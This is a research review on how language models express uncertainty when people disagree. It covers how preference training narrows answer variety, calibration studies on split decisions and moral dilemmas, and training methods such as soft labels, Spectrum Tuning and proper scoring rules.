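### A model can lose variety without losing calibration

How often a model gives an answer is different from how much doubt the answer expresses. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If a model starts out giving each answer equally often and β is 0.1, then by the version of their formula for several answers, it would choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time after training.

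A model that named each policy as often as people do would match the variety in people's answers, but each user would still see only one policy, perhaps presented as the obvious solution. A model that always replied that people are divided, with a bare majority for the minimum wage, would describe the split correctly even though its answers never varied.

Lost variety therefore counts as overconfidence when a researcher treats the probabilities of the answers as the model's confidence, as in the multiple-choice tests. In conversation, users see only the words, and what matters is whether those words mention the disagreement. (Measuring confidence in a model's own words needs different methods.)

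Preference training can make a language model much more or much less likely to mention that people disagree, depending on whether raters slightly favor or disfavor balanced answers. Suppose raters are evenly split between answers A and B, and a third answer, C, explains both sides. The model starts out equally likely to give each answer and is trained with a β of 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer C to either one-sided answer, the model learns to give C about 97% of the time. If 60% instead prefer either one-sided answer to C, it gives C less than 1% of the time.

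### Do raters penalize hedging?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined datasets used for preference training and found that people were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. If the same bias applies to answers about divided opinion, preference training will teach models to leave out the disagreement. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the finding, since a rater who dislikes "I'm not sure" as an answer about a capital city may be happy to read that people disagree about euthanasia.

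Language models used as judges show a related bias, often picking a winner when raters disagree. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots and sometimes to produce training preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. An ideal judge would declare a tie on many more of the pairs where raters disagreed.

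They also tested how a judge scores different responses to unclear requests. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while answers that asked the user for clarification averaged 6.9. In a small sample from a chatbot benchmark, answers that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases. So this judge gave lower scores to one kind of caution, asking for clarification, but high scores to answers that laid out several possibilities, which are closer to what a user needs on a disputed question.

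Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks so that judges don't punish reasonable caution. This would make comparisons between chatbots fairer, but it would also make those benchmarks useless for detecting models that overstate agreement.

### Models before and after post-training

The damage to calibration seems to extend beyond Mistral-7B. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on Qwen3-4B, another small open model, using the same data for each. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on correct answers, gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO both made calibration worse.

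The DPO comparisons in that experiment always paired a correct answer with a wrong or empty one, so the data contained no disagreement for the model to preserve. In the two-answer formula, p = 1, which makes the ideal reward gap infinite and the final probability 100% for any β above zero. In practice, the probability stays below 100% only because real training is limited. A unanimity filter makes ordinary preference data more like this, because every remaining pair has a clear winner.

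Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, made a much broader comparison using their dataset Psych-201, which contains about 26 million responses by 208,000 people in psychology experiments. They measured the probability each language model gave to each participant's actual response, which amounts to cross-entropy against sampled labels. In almost every direct comparison, post-trained models did worse than the text predictors they came from.

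The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. But the differences grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

Overconfidence can explain only part of this. If post-training only made a model more certain of the same responses, its most likely response would still match people's as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often, so post-training had also changed which responses were most likely. Some of that change is deliberate, since an assistant trained to solve logic puzzles correctly will be worse at predicting people's mistakes. Post-training also includes much more than preference comparisons, so the study can't show how much of the change they caused.

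Not all post-training has this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from some of the experiments, became 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting people's responses in new ones.

Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can also remove a model's ability to argue for either side on request. Llama-3.1 could do this on 88% of the multiple-choice questions before supervised fine-tuning towards one side, and on under 1% afterwards. Practice at recognizing which answer belonged to which side raised this to 95%, while the model mostly kept its new default. A model that defaults to one side may therefore still be able to represent the other, but developers have to test this separately.

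### Should developers filter preference pairs by agreement?

Filtering can improve preference data, mostly by removing careless or mistaken labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that uses two reward models to decide whether to keep or reverse each recorded preference. People agreed with 86% of the preferences it kept, compared with 69% when a single older reward model did the filtering. They also agreed with 92% of its reversals.

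Gains in the trained language models tend to be smaller. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model labelled comparisons for a larger one. Training on only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident raised the larger model's score, based on a separate reward model, from 66.7% to 70.0%. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), removing people who seemed inattentive raised a DPO model's win rate from 60% to 64% when the paired answers came from two different models, but left it at 59% when both came from the same one. This filter removes unreliable people, so it is less likely to discard honest disagreement.

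MultiPref allows a test closer to filtering by agreement, because its raters recorded how confident they were in each choice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that filtering by this confidence modestly improved DPO on two measures of answer quality and slightly worsened it on a third. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that dropping inconsistent items may discard valid information along with noise. This is a serious concern because Zhang and colleagues found that errors played a part in no more than a quarter of the disputed pairs they examined.

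A developer can also keep the pairs people disagree on and change what the reward model learns from them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, trains rewards to reproduce the share of people who prefer each answer.

None of these experiments varies only the agreement filter and measures the finished language model's uncertainty. Win rates and reward scores don't measure that uncertainty, just as accuracy doesn't measure a classifier's. A direct test could use MultiPref's individual votes to train one model on unanimous pairs and another on an equally large random sample, both with the same β. The two-answer formula predicts that both models would overstate agreement, the filtered one more so, and that the difference would be clearest on close splits.

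## How much uncertainty do language models express when people disagree?

Language models are usually a little less confident about questions that divide people, but the drop is often too small for a user to notice. Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which a model chooses a label or verdict. Researchers know much less about how chatbots describe disagreement in ordinary conversation.

### Four ways to convey doubt

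Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong for parents to read a teenager's private messages, and surveys show that 55% of people think it is. The same chatbot could convey its doubt in four ways that don't fit together. (The figures are invented.)

| Form | What the model conveys |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of its next words | 96% "Yes", 4% "No" |
| Stated percentage | "I'm 75% confident that it's wrong." |
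| Hedging language | "It's arguably wrong in many cases." |
| Description of opinion | "People are almost evenly divided on this." |

The last three are the model's *expressed uncertainty*, the doubt it conveys in its answer. Users don't normally see the next-word probabilities. Researchers read them directly from the model or estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

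The model looks nearly certain in the first row, but the question looks wide open in the last. Both rows could be accurate, since a model can strongly favor one verdict and still correctly estimate that people are divided. The first two rows are harder to reconcile, because if both measure the model's confidence in the same verdict, at least one of them is wrong.

Small models often state a confidence that differs from the probability they give their answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five open models on hard exam questions with ten options each. The models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the probability they gave to the letter they chose, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. On four easier tasks, their stated confidence was typically calibrated about as well as the probabilities, or better.

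Next-word probabilities can also hide a model's doubt. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of starting its answer with "Yes", 5% with "No" and 75% with "That depends". A researcher who counts only the two permitted answers, "Yes" and "No", will rescale them to 80% and 20% and leave out the model's most likely response. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured ECE with and without rescaling on tasks with fixed labels, and the choice changed ECE by an average of 15 points.

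"60% of people say yes" is also a different claim from "I am 60% sure", because the first describes how a population answers and the second describes confidence that an answer is right. A model can assign a 95% probability to the claim that 60% of people say yes, and the same probability to the claim that those people are wrong.

### Three kinds of contested question

A good answer should report different things depending on what people disagree about. A hospital with one donor kidney and two patients could face three kinds of disagreement.

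The doctors may disagree about a fact nobody knows yet, such as which patient would live longer with the kidney. A good response would give a probability, perhaps 70% for the younger patient, with the evidence for it and any test result that could change it. A poll in which 60% of the public picked the younger patient would add almost no evidence, though disagreement among transplant specialists would be a reason for caution.

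They may instead face an ambiguous case under a shared rule. Suppose the hospital excludes "heavy drinkers", and one patient has six drinks every Saturday and none on other days. Everyone accepts the rule and knows the facts, but the wording doesn't settle the case. A good response would give the more natural reading, explain that "heavy" is ambiguous, and estimate how doctors applying the rule would split. It might also suggest asking whoever wrote the rule. Here "60%" clearly means the share of trained people who would exclude the patient.

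The third kind is a conflict of values. One patient is 32 and has no dependents, and the other is 55 and supports two people. Even if everyone agreed about survival and the rule, some would put the younger patient first and others the one with dependents. A good response would explain what each choice gives up and, if a decent survey exists, report how opinions split and who took part. It could also give the model's own view, clearly labelled as such. "I am 60% sure" would be a poor substitute because the user couldn't tell what the model was unsure about.

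### Confidence on split decisions

The clearest measurements of stated confidence involve the second kind of question. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested three small language models on 2,100 decisions about whether high-school students' explanations of their maths met a written criterion. Three expert graders judged each one and were unanimous on 90%. The models gave their own verdicts and stated the probability that each verdict was correct.

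| Model | Stated confidence, unanimous decisions | Stated confidence, split decisions | Accuracy against majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.9% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.4% | 98.0% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.4% | 76.9% | 88.2% |

All three models were less confident when the graders disagreed. Claude Haiku's confidence fell by 7.6 points and Gemini Flash Lite's by only 1.4. The smaller drop is statistically significant, but a teacher who saw "98%" would have no reason to suspect that the experts disagreed. Gemini Flash Lite used only three different confidence values in the test, compared with 13 for Claude Haiku and 36 for GPT nano.

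The models were also less confident about decisions that took the graders longer, with correlations of −0.43 for Claude Haiku, −0.27 for GPT nano and −0.18 for Gemini Flash Lite. Burleigh cautions that such correlations don't establish why a model's confidence falls, so they are weak evidence that the models detect ambiguity itself.

When three graders split 2–1, a verdict can agree with at most 67% of them. All three models' stated confidence was above 67%, but this doesn't prove they were overconfident, because they were asked whether the verdict was correct, not how many graders would agree with it. Under Condorcet's assumptions, if each grader is right 90% of the time, a 2–1 majority is also right 90% of the time. Claude Haiku's 83% could be a reasonable probability that the verdict is correct and still be far too high as a forecast of the share of graders who agree.

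The criteria were also fairly easy to apply. Chance-corrected agreement between the graders was at least 0.70 on all seven, so the test contains few of the vague standards on which people disagree most.

*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with annotators' votes. Two open eight-billion-parameter models judged whether texts were sarcastic, positive or offensive. An answer of "sarcastic" with 80% confidence counted as an 80–20 prediction, and its score was its distance from the annotators' vote shares. This measure is the same as DistCE, where zero is a perfect match. The last column gives the approximate score of a model that always answers 50–50, calculated from the average agreement in each dataset.

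| Task | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 | Always 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Positive or negative emotion | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Offensiveness | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Without special training, the models' stated confidence was worse than no information on sarcasm and only slightly better than none on most of the rest. Much of the sarcasm error came from wrong answers. The models matched the majority label only about half the time, and a confident wrong answer is far from the votes. Adding two solved examples to the prompt made the models more accurate but slightly increased their average distance from the votes.

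Comparing several models may identify disputed items better than asking one model how sure it is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had divided human coders, and also agreed less with a human coder on them. A developer could therefore treat disagreement between different models as a warning, though it doesn't show whether the text is ambiguous or just difficult.

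### Tests with known answers

Lu and colleagues point out that most research on stated confidence uses questions that have an answer key. These tests show whether a model expresses less confidence when it is more likely to be wrong, which matters for unsettled facts but has little bearing on conflicts of values.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 100 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence was well calibrated, with an ECE of 4.8% and 2.9%. They did far better than the small models did on Karmakar and Chatterjee's exam questions, but the trivia was also far easier. Both models got over 90% right, so they would have looked well calibrated even if they had given 95% confidence for every answer.

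Other measures of confidence in the same answers gave different results. When the researchers asked DeepSeek in a second request how likely its answer was to be right, its average stated confidence fell to 78%, although 91% of the answers were correct. Rephrasing that request in two equivalent ways changed the stated confidence by an average of 4 to 8 points in the two models.

Asking each question three more times was the least reliable check. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers were the same all three times, as were two of Claude's eight. A model that keeps giving the same answer may therefore have firmly learned a mistake.

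Meyer and colleagues left a question about the origin of French fries out of their results because its answer is disputed. That was reasonable in a test of correctness, but it works like a small agreement filter, since it removes the one question to which a good answer would have described a dispute.

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how confident they were in answers to exam questions, placing identical answers either in the model's own previous message or in the user's. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The gap was 27 points when the models instead chose from seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers.

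If this carries over to contested questions, a chatbot that has just taken a side will overstate its certainty when the user asks how sure it is. None of these studies tested this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues traced most of the models' poor calibration to post-training, which is consistent with the effects of preference training.

### Moral dilemmas and opinion surveys

On moral questions that divide people, models tend to give the same verdict repeatedly. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The dilemmas had an average of 32 verdicts each from commenters. The researchers asked ten models for a verdict and a reason, repeating each question as many times as there were human verdicts on it.

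The models came close to the human split when commenters largely agreed. But on the most evenly divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. If people split 50–50 on a dilemma, a gap that size means the models gave one verdict about 84% of the time, usually "acceptable". Telling the models to answer as people of various ages and genders didn't help. A mixed panel of models did slightly better, differing from the human share by about 30 points on the same dilemmas.

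The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's top ten. This evidence is useful because it covers what the models wrote as well as which verdict they picked.

Some of the gap may come from the method. Russo and colleagues had a language model rewrite each post so that it wouldn't match text in the other models' training data. The commenters had judged the original version, and a detail lost in the rewrite could easily change the judgement in a close case. Reddit commenters are also an unusual population, and most of the models date from 2024.

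In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger pattern in choices between two patients. They used 14 pairs that differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and gave each model the full set 60 times. Minority choices made up 17% of people's answers but only 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes similar findings for the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models' choices mostly matched people's average preferences but followed them almost without exception.

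Consistency isn't necessarily a fault. One person who answered the same kidney question 60 times would probably be consistent too, so comparing a model with a crowd exaggerates the model's rigidity. Dickerson and colleagues' other result is harder to explain this way. When the models could express indecision, for example by choosing a coin flip, they rarely did and usually picked a patient, whereas people chose such options much more often.

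Hedging is an imperfect sign that people disagree. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models' verdicts change when someone retells the same conflict, reports that models used slightly more tentative language when the narrator was self-critical. Some change is reasonable, because an admission of fault can be evidence. But a user can't tell whether a "perhaps" reflects divided opinion or the tone of the story.

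Opinion surveys are a more direct source of data on how people's opinions divide. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reviews studies that give such surveys to language models, and these often find that the models' answers don't match those of some human population. But most of the surveys are multiple-choice, so they don't test the open-ended answers that users read. A newer measure, OvertonScore, comes closer to testing these by calculating the share of views within the normal range of public debate that a response includes. It rewards a response for mentioning a view but doesn't measure whether the response states how many people hold it.

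### Company rules on contested topics

AI companies ask their models to be honest about uncertainty and fair to opposing views, but their published political tests mainly measure fairness. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model to behave. An outside summary of the document lists being "calibrated" and free of "epistemic cowardice", or deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy, under honesty. In its own overview, Anthropic asks for nuance and good judgment under "moral uncertainty and disagreement". These aims can conflict, because a cautious answer to a divisive question may accurately reflect uncertainty or may just avoid controversy.

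According to Fortune (2025), the instructions that accompany every Claude conversation tell the model not to volunteer political opinions, to use neutral terms, and to describe opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". A description passes if people who hold the view would accept it as their own.

OpenAI revised its rules in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the new version's five values is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The document also warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for the user's. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar overall to the previous one but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so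 they give little guidance on difficult cases, which include most contested questions.

Anthropic tests political fairness by sending a model pairs of requests that take opposing sides of the same topic. A model scores badly if, for example, it defends one position at length and the other in a single sentence. In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic reports that the more recent Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%. The company admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

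OpenAI's own test penalises refusals without a valid reason and one-sided coverage of topics with "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". People often disagree about whether a topic has several legitimate viewpoints, so the test depends on someone deciding that first.

A model can score highly on either test and still describe public opinion badly. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against a policy, then tell users that the country is evenly split when 85% of people support it.

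*Polistemics* (2026) gets closer to testing such descriptions by examining how GPT, Claude and Qwen models report the positions of German and Dutch political parties. With good source material, scores for individual German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The gaps grew when the material was incomplete. In the worst case, where the relevant information was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the others. Most of the gaps between parties came from poor calibration and unfaithful use of the sources, while partiality contributed little. So a model can treat parties unequally without favouring any of them, by expressing too little uncertainty when it lacks information about one.

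### Should public disagreement lower a model's confidence?

One argument for deferring to disagreement is that when careful people with the same information reach opposite conclusions, at least some of them are mistaken, and there is no special reason to assume that the model isn't mistaken too. Another argument is about respect. Dickerson and colleagues worry that a model that always returns the same choice hides reasonable disagreement and makes one option look authoritative, which makes the decision harder to challenge.

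*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) applies the argument to politics. AI systems will probably become the main way people learn about politics, so their answers could shift opinion on a large scale. Accuracy doesn't solve this, since a selection of true facts can still mislead. Under Stray's proposed standard, *maximum equal approval*, the same percentage of people on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible.

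Critics of deferring to the majority can point to cases where the majority is wrong. Suppose 60% of people in a survey name Sydney as the capital of Australia and 40% name Canberra. Canberra is correct, and a model that knows this has no reason to become less sure. The survey even supports Canberra, because hardly anyone would name it if Sydney were the capital. Which answer the survey supports depends on how likely the observed split would be if each answer were true, not on which answer is more popular.

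Official answers can also be wrong. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model correctly answered eight. Lowering its confidence to match the key would have made the model worse.

If 97 of 100 specialists accept an explanation and the public is split 60–40, the public split mostly reflects how widely the explanation has spread. A model that presents the two sides as equals misleads the user, who learns that people disagree but not that nearly all specialists agree. However, specialists can share a mistake, especially if they all rely on the same few studies.

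Much of this dispute comes from confusing describing a disagreement with being unsure. A model can be 99% confident in an answer and still explain the opposing view in terms its supporters would accept. Respect is a good reason to do that, but it isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. Disagreement should lower a model's confidence only if it provides information about the question, which depends on who disagrees, what they know and whether they judged independently.

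Stray's proposal still works poorly when one side rejects an established fact. If 90% of one side and 30% of the other would approve of an accurate answer, while 50% of each would approve of a vaguer one, the equal-approval rule favours the vaguer answer. The rule therefore works much better for conflicts of values than for disputes about facts. Stray intends it for controversial topics, so a developer who adopts it has to decide which controversies it should cover.

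When people disagree about how a shared rule applies to an ambiguous case, a model should usually be less confident. If trained graders who understand a criterion disagree about a student's answer, that is direct evidence that the criterion doesn't clearly settle the case, and no hidden fact is likely to prove one of them right.

Conflicts of values are the hardest of the three. Majorities once accepted slavery, so 60% support for a moral view doesn't make it 60% likely to be right. The division of opinion isn't a neutral standard that a model should reproduce either, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* notes that the survey studies don't claim it is. But if people split 60 to 40 on whether a parent should get a kidney before a younger patient, a model has no answer key to show that the 40% are mistaken. It can report the split accurately without treating it as a measure of its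 own doubt.

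## How can language models be trained to convey disagreement?

A developer can train a language model on all the answers a group of people gave to a question, instead of only the most common one. Several methods do this, and most bring the model's probabilities closer to people's votes. Researchers have tested much less often whether the model then tells users that people disagree.

### Fine-tuning on votes

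The simplest method is to train on soft labels, as in the classifier experiments. Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on ChaosNLI, on 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs, many of them disputed, and on POPQUORN, a set of 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness by about seven people. They used existing models to turn each text or photograph into a list of numbers, then trained a small network on those numbers, without retraining a language model.

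| Dataset | KL divergence, majority → soft labels | Accuracy against majority labels, majority → soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 0.596 → 0.406 | 78.5% → 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 → 0.319 | 51.8% → 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 → 0.361 | 52.0% → 52.0% |

Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the reductions in their table are 32% for the photographs and 13% and 16% for the others, which average about 20%. Soft labels also helped the network identify disputed items. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of its predictions and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Kohli trained a whole language model on soft labels and reached 0.64 on the same dataset, so training only a small network probably misses much of the possible gain.

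Soft labels don't always help. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained simple classifiers to recognize 28 emotions in Reddit comments with three to five votes each. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions and the votes, which is zero when the two distributions match. It was 0.52 with majority labels and 0.53 to 0.54 with soft labels. The soft-label models seem to have been too uncertain, because sharpening their probabilities with a temperature of about 0.7 lowered the divergence to between 0.47 and 0.48. But *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which using soft labels, or treating each vote as a separate example, did better than more complex methods.

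A study of political tweets shows that a small test can easily mislead. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa to find arguments that leave a step unstated in tweets about vaccines and immigration. For example, someone who refuses a vaccine "because" they want children is assuming that it causes infertility. Switching from majority labels to soft labels raised recall, the share of these arguments that the model found, from 0.608 to 0.706.

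The test set had only 149 tweets, about 51 of them with a hidden argument, so the improvement amounts to five tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, recall was slightly lower with soft labels (0.648 compared with 0.671). Pastor and Oostdijk warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of disagreement. The two models also used different penalties, and the soft labels came from the Dawid–Skene aggregator instead of raw vote shares.

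Their follow-up, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), used vote shares and trained each model five times, but did not reproduce the earlier gain in recall. This time the majority-label model had the higher recall, 0.898 compared with 0.706, though it also raised many more false alarms. After the researchers tuned the probability at which each model reported a hidden argument, the two kinds of label gave about the same F1.

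Pastor and Oostdijk got better results by training a model to predict how many of the five annotators would find a hidden argument. It outputs two numbers for each tweet, one for which way readers lean and one for its confidence in that lean. Its F1 was no higher than the soft-label model's, but its calibration error against the votes was 1.7%, compared with 11.4% for the soft-label model. It was also better at identifying disputed tweets, although the rank correlation with the votes' entropy was still only 0.28.

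### Correcting a language model's predictions

A developer can also leave a language model unchanged and correct its predictions about how people will answer. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 models and three opinion surveys in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. They obtained predictions in several ways, including asking a model what share of people would choose each option, and asking for its own answer five times and counting the results. They then fitted a regression to estimate the actual shares from the predicted ones. If a model predicted 60% for options that only 25% of people chose, the regression lowered such predictions.

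| Source of the prediction | Match with the survey before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stated shares | 80 | 85 |
| Counts of repeated answers | 64 | 85 |

These scores are averages for the strongest model in each of five families, and 100 is a perfect match. Before any correction, the shares the models stated matched public opinion much more closely than the spread of their own answers did. A model that always takes the same side may therefore still be able to estimate roughly how people divide.

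Across all settings, correction raised the score by an average of 16 points on questions not used to fit it, and one to ten example distributions could be enough to fit it. But some of this improvement may have little to do with the models' predictions. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for the general population were exactly 80.3, although they came from four different models, probably because the regression gave every option the same share regardless of the prediction. The correction also made predictions worse for some demographic groups.

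### Spectrum Tuning, step by step

Training the language model itself can teach it more about which questions divide people. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on survey results reduced the distance between the model's predictions and people's answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives. The improvement carried over to new topics, demographic groups and survey organizations. New topics may be harder to predict than new populations, since models in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) did slightly worse on unseen questions than on unseen countries.

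*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, ratings of chatbot answers, poems and random numbers. Suppose one survey asks whether a town should ban cars from its center, and 60% of residents say yes.

1. The developer writes a short description of the task and adds a series of questions and answers in random order. In about half the data, all the answers in a series come from the same person.
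2. The model predicts each answer from the description and everything before that answer.
3. The developer computes the penalty on the answers only, not on the description or the questions.
4. The developer adjusts the model's weights to lower the penalty, and goes through the data only once.

The penalty for one series is

L = −Σⱼ log q(yⱼ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

Here z is the description, xⱼ is the j-th question, yⱼ is the answer a person gave, and q is the probability the model assigned to that answer.

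If the car question comes first, the model has no information about the person answering. The residents' answers work as sampled labels, so the model's average penalty is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 60%. Training on each answer only once gives it little chance to memorize individual answers. If the question comes later, the model can use the person's earlier answers. For example, it can learn that someone who opposed three other limits on driving will probably say no.

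In a fifth of the series, the developer leaves out the description, so the model has to infer the task from the answers. The developer doesn't penalize the model for the first answer in these series, because the model could only guess it.

Sorensen and colleagues tested three models on seven datasets from sources outside the training data. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions was 0.228 for the standard chat versions, 0.083 for the original text predictors and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Most of the improvement over the chat versions therefore came from starting with a model that hadn't gone through ordinary post-training. But the text predictors put only about half their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% after Spectrum Tuning, so the tuned models are much easier to use.

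The kind of training data also affected the divergence. With about 3,900 series, it was 0.086 after training on varied answers and 0.111 after training on tasks with one right answer.

The benefits carried over less well to free text. The tuned models predicted people's written answers about as well as the original text predictors in 28 of 33 comparisons, better in four and worse in one. Sorensen and colleagues didn't train the tuned models for chat, and the models often failed to follow instructions such as a word limit. The researchers suggest that developers may need separate models for chat and for matching distributions if the two aims conflict too much.

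### Rewarding an accurate percentage

After Spectrum Tuning, a model asked about the car ban would say yes to about 60 users in 100 and no to the rest. Each user would still see only one side, as with Slocum and colleagues' method for keeping answers varied during preference training. To express the uncertainty in a single answer, a developer can reward the model for stating an accurate percentage.

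An ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to express doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a *proper scoring rule*, a measure on which a model gets its best average score by stating the true probability. With the Brier score, the reward is

R = c − (s − c)²

where s is the stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

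p − p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s²

The slope of the average reward with respect to s is 2(p − s), so the average reward is highest when s = p. If p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 99% gives only 0.21.

On a contested question, the developer has to decide when to set c to 1. If c is 1 when the model's answer matches an answer key, the model learns to estimate the probability that its answer is right. If c is 1 when a randomly chosen person agrees with the answer, the model learns to estimate the share of people who agree.

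Other rewards can have the same optimum. *SanSi* (2026) describes one that subtracts the probability the model assigned to its answer, and shows that on average this also minimizes the Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) cautions that rules with the same optimum can still give a model different training signals when data is limited.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list several answers in one response, with a confidence for each. For an underweight patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, it listed tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On a set of medical cases, its lists of three averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. The lists also took less than half as much text. But the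 first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

This format would suit a contested question because a model could list both positions with the share of people who hold each. Puri and colleagues tested it only on diagnosis, factual questions and programming.

### Predicting the groups behind a split

An even split between two answers can mean that half the population is sure of one and half is sure of the other, or that everyone is torn. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to tell these cases apart. Their example is a painting of a river at night that makes half its viewers content and the other half sad.

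One model lists up to four beliefs that viewers might hold, such as "this is a peaceful evening" and "this reminds me of a distant home". It estimates how common each belief is and how people who hold it would answer. It then weights those answers by how common each belief is to predict how the whole population would answer.

During training, Bayes' rule determines which belief should learn from each person's answer. Suppose the two beliefs are equally common, and the model predicts that 10% of those who see a peaceful evening and 90% of those reminded of home would choose "sad". When someone chooses "sad", the homesick belief receives this share of the credit:

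(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The developer rewards the predictions for each belief according to how well they fit the answers credited to that belief. When the data includes facts about annotators, such as their political party or language, the method also uses these as evidence of which belief each annotator holds.

Li and colleagues compared several methods on US opinion surveys, using the same small language model for each. They tested it on questions it hadn't trained on and gave it no information about the people surveyed.

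| Training | Jensen–Shannon divergence from everyone's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.060 |
| Reward only for matching a person's answer | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuning on the distribution of answers | 0.036 |
| Reward based on a proper scoring rule | 0.036 |
| Belief groups | 0.020 |

Rewarding the model for matching a person's answer made it three times worse than no training, because that reward favored the most common answer. Fine-tuning and the proper scoring rule did equally well, which suggests that the target matters more than the training method. Belief groups did better, but training with them generated about three times as much text per question as the other reward-based methods.

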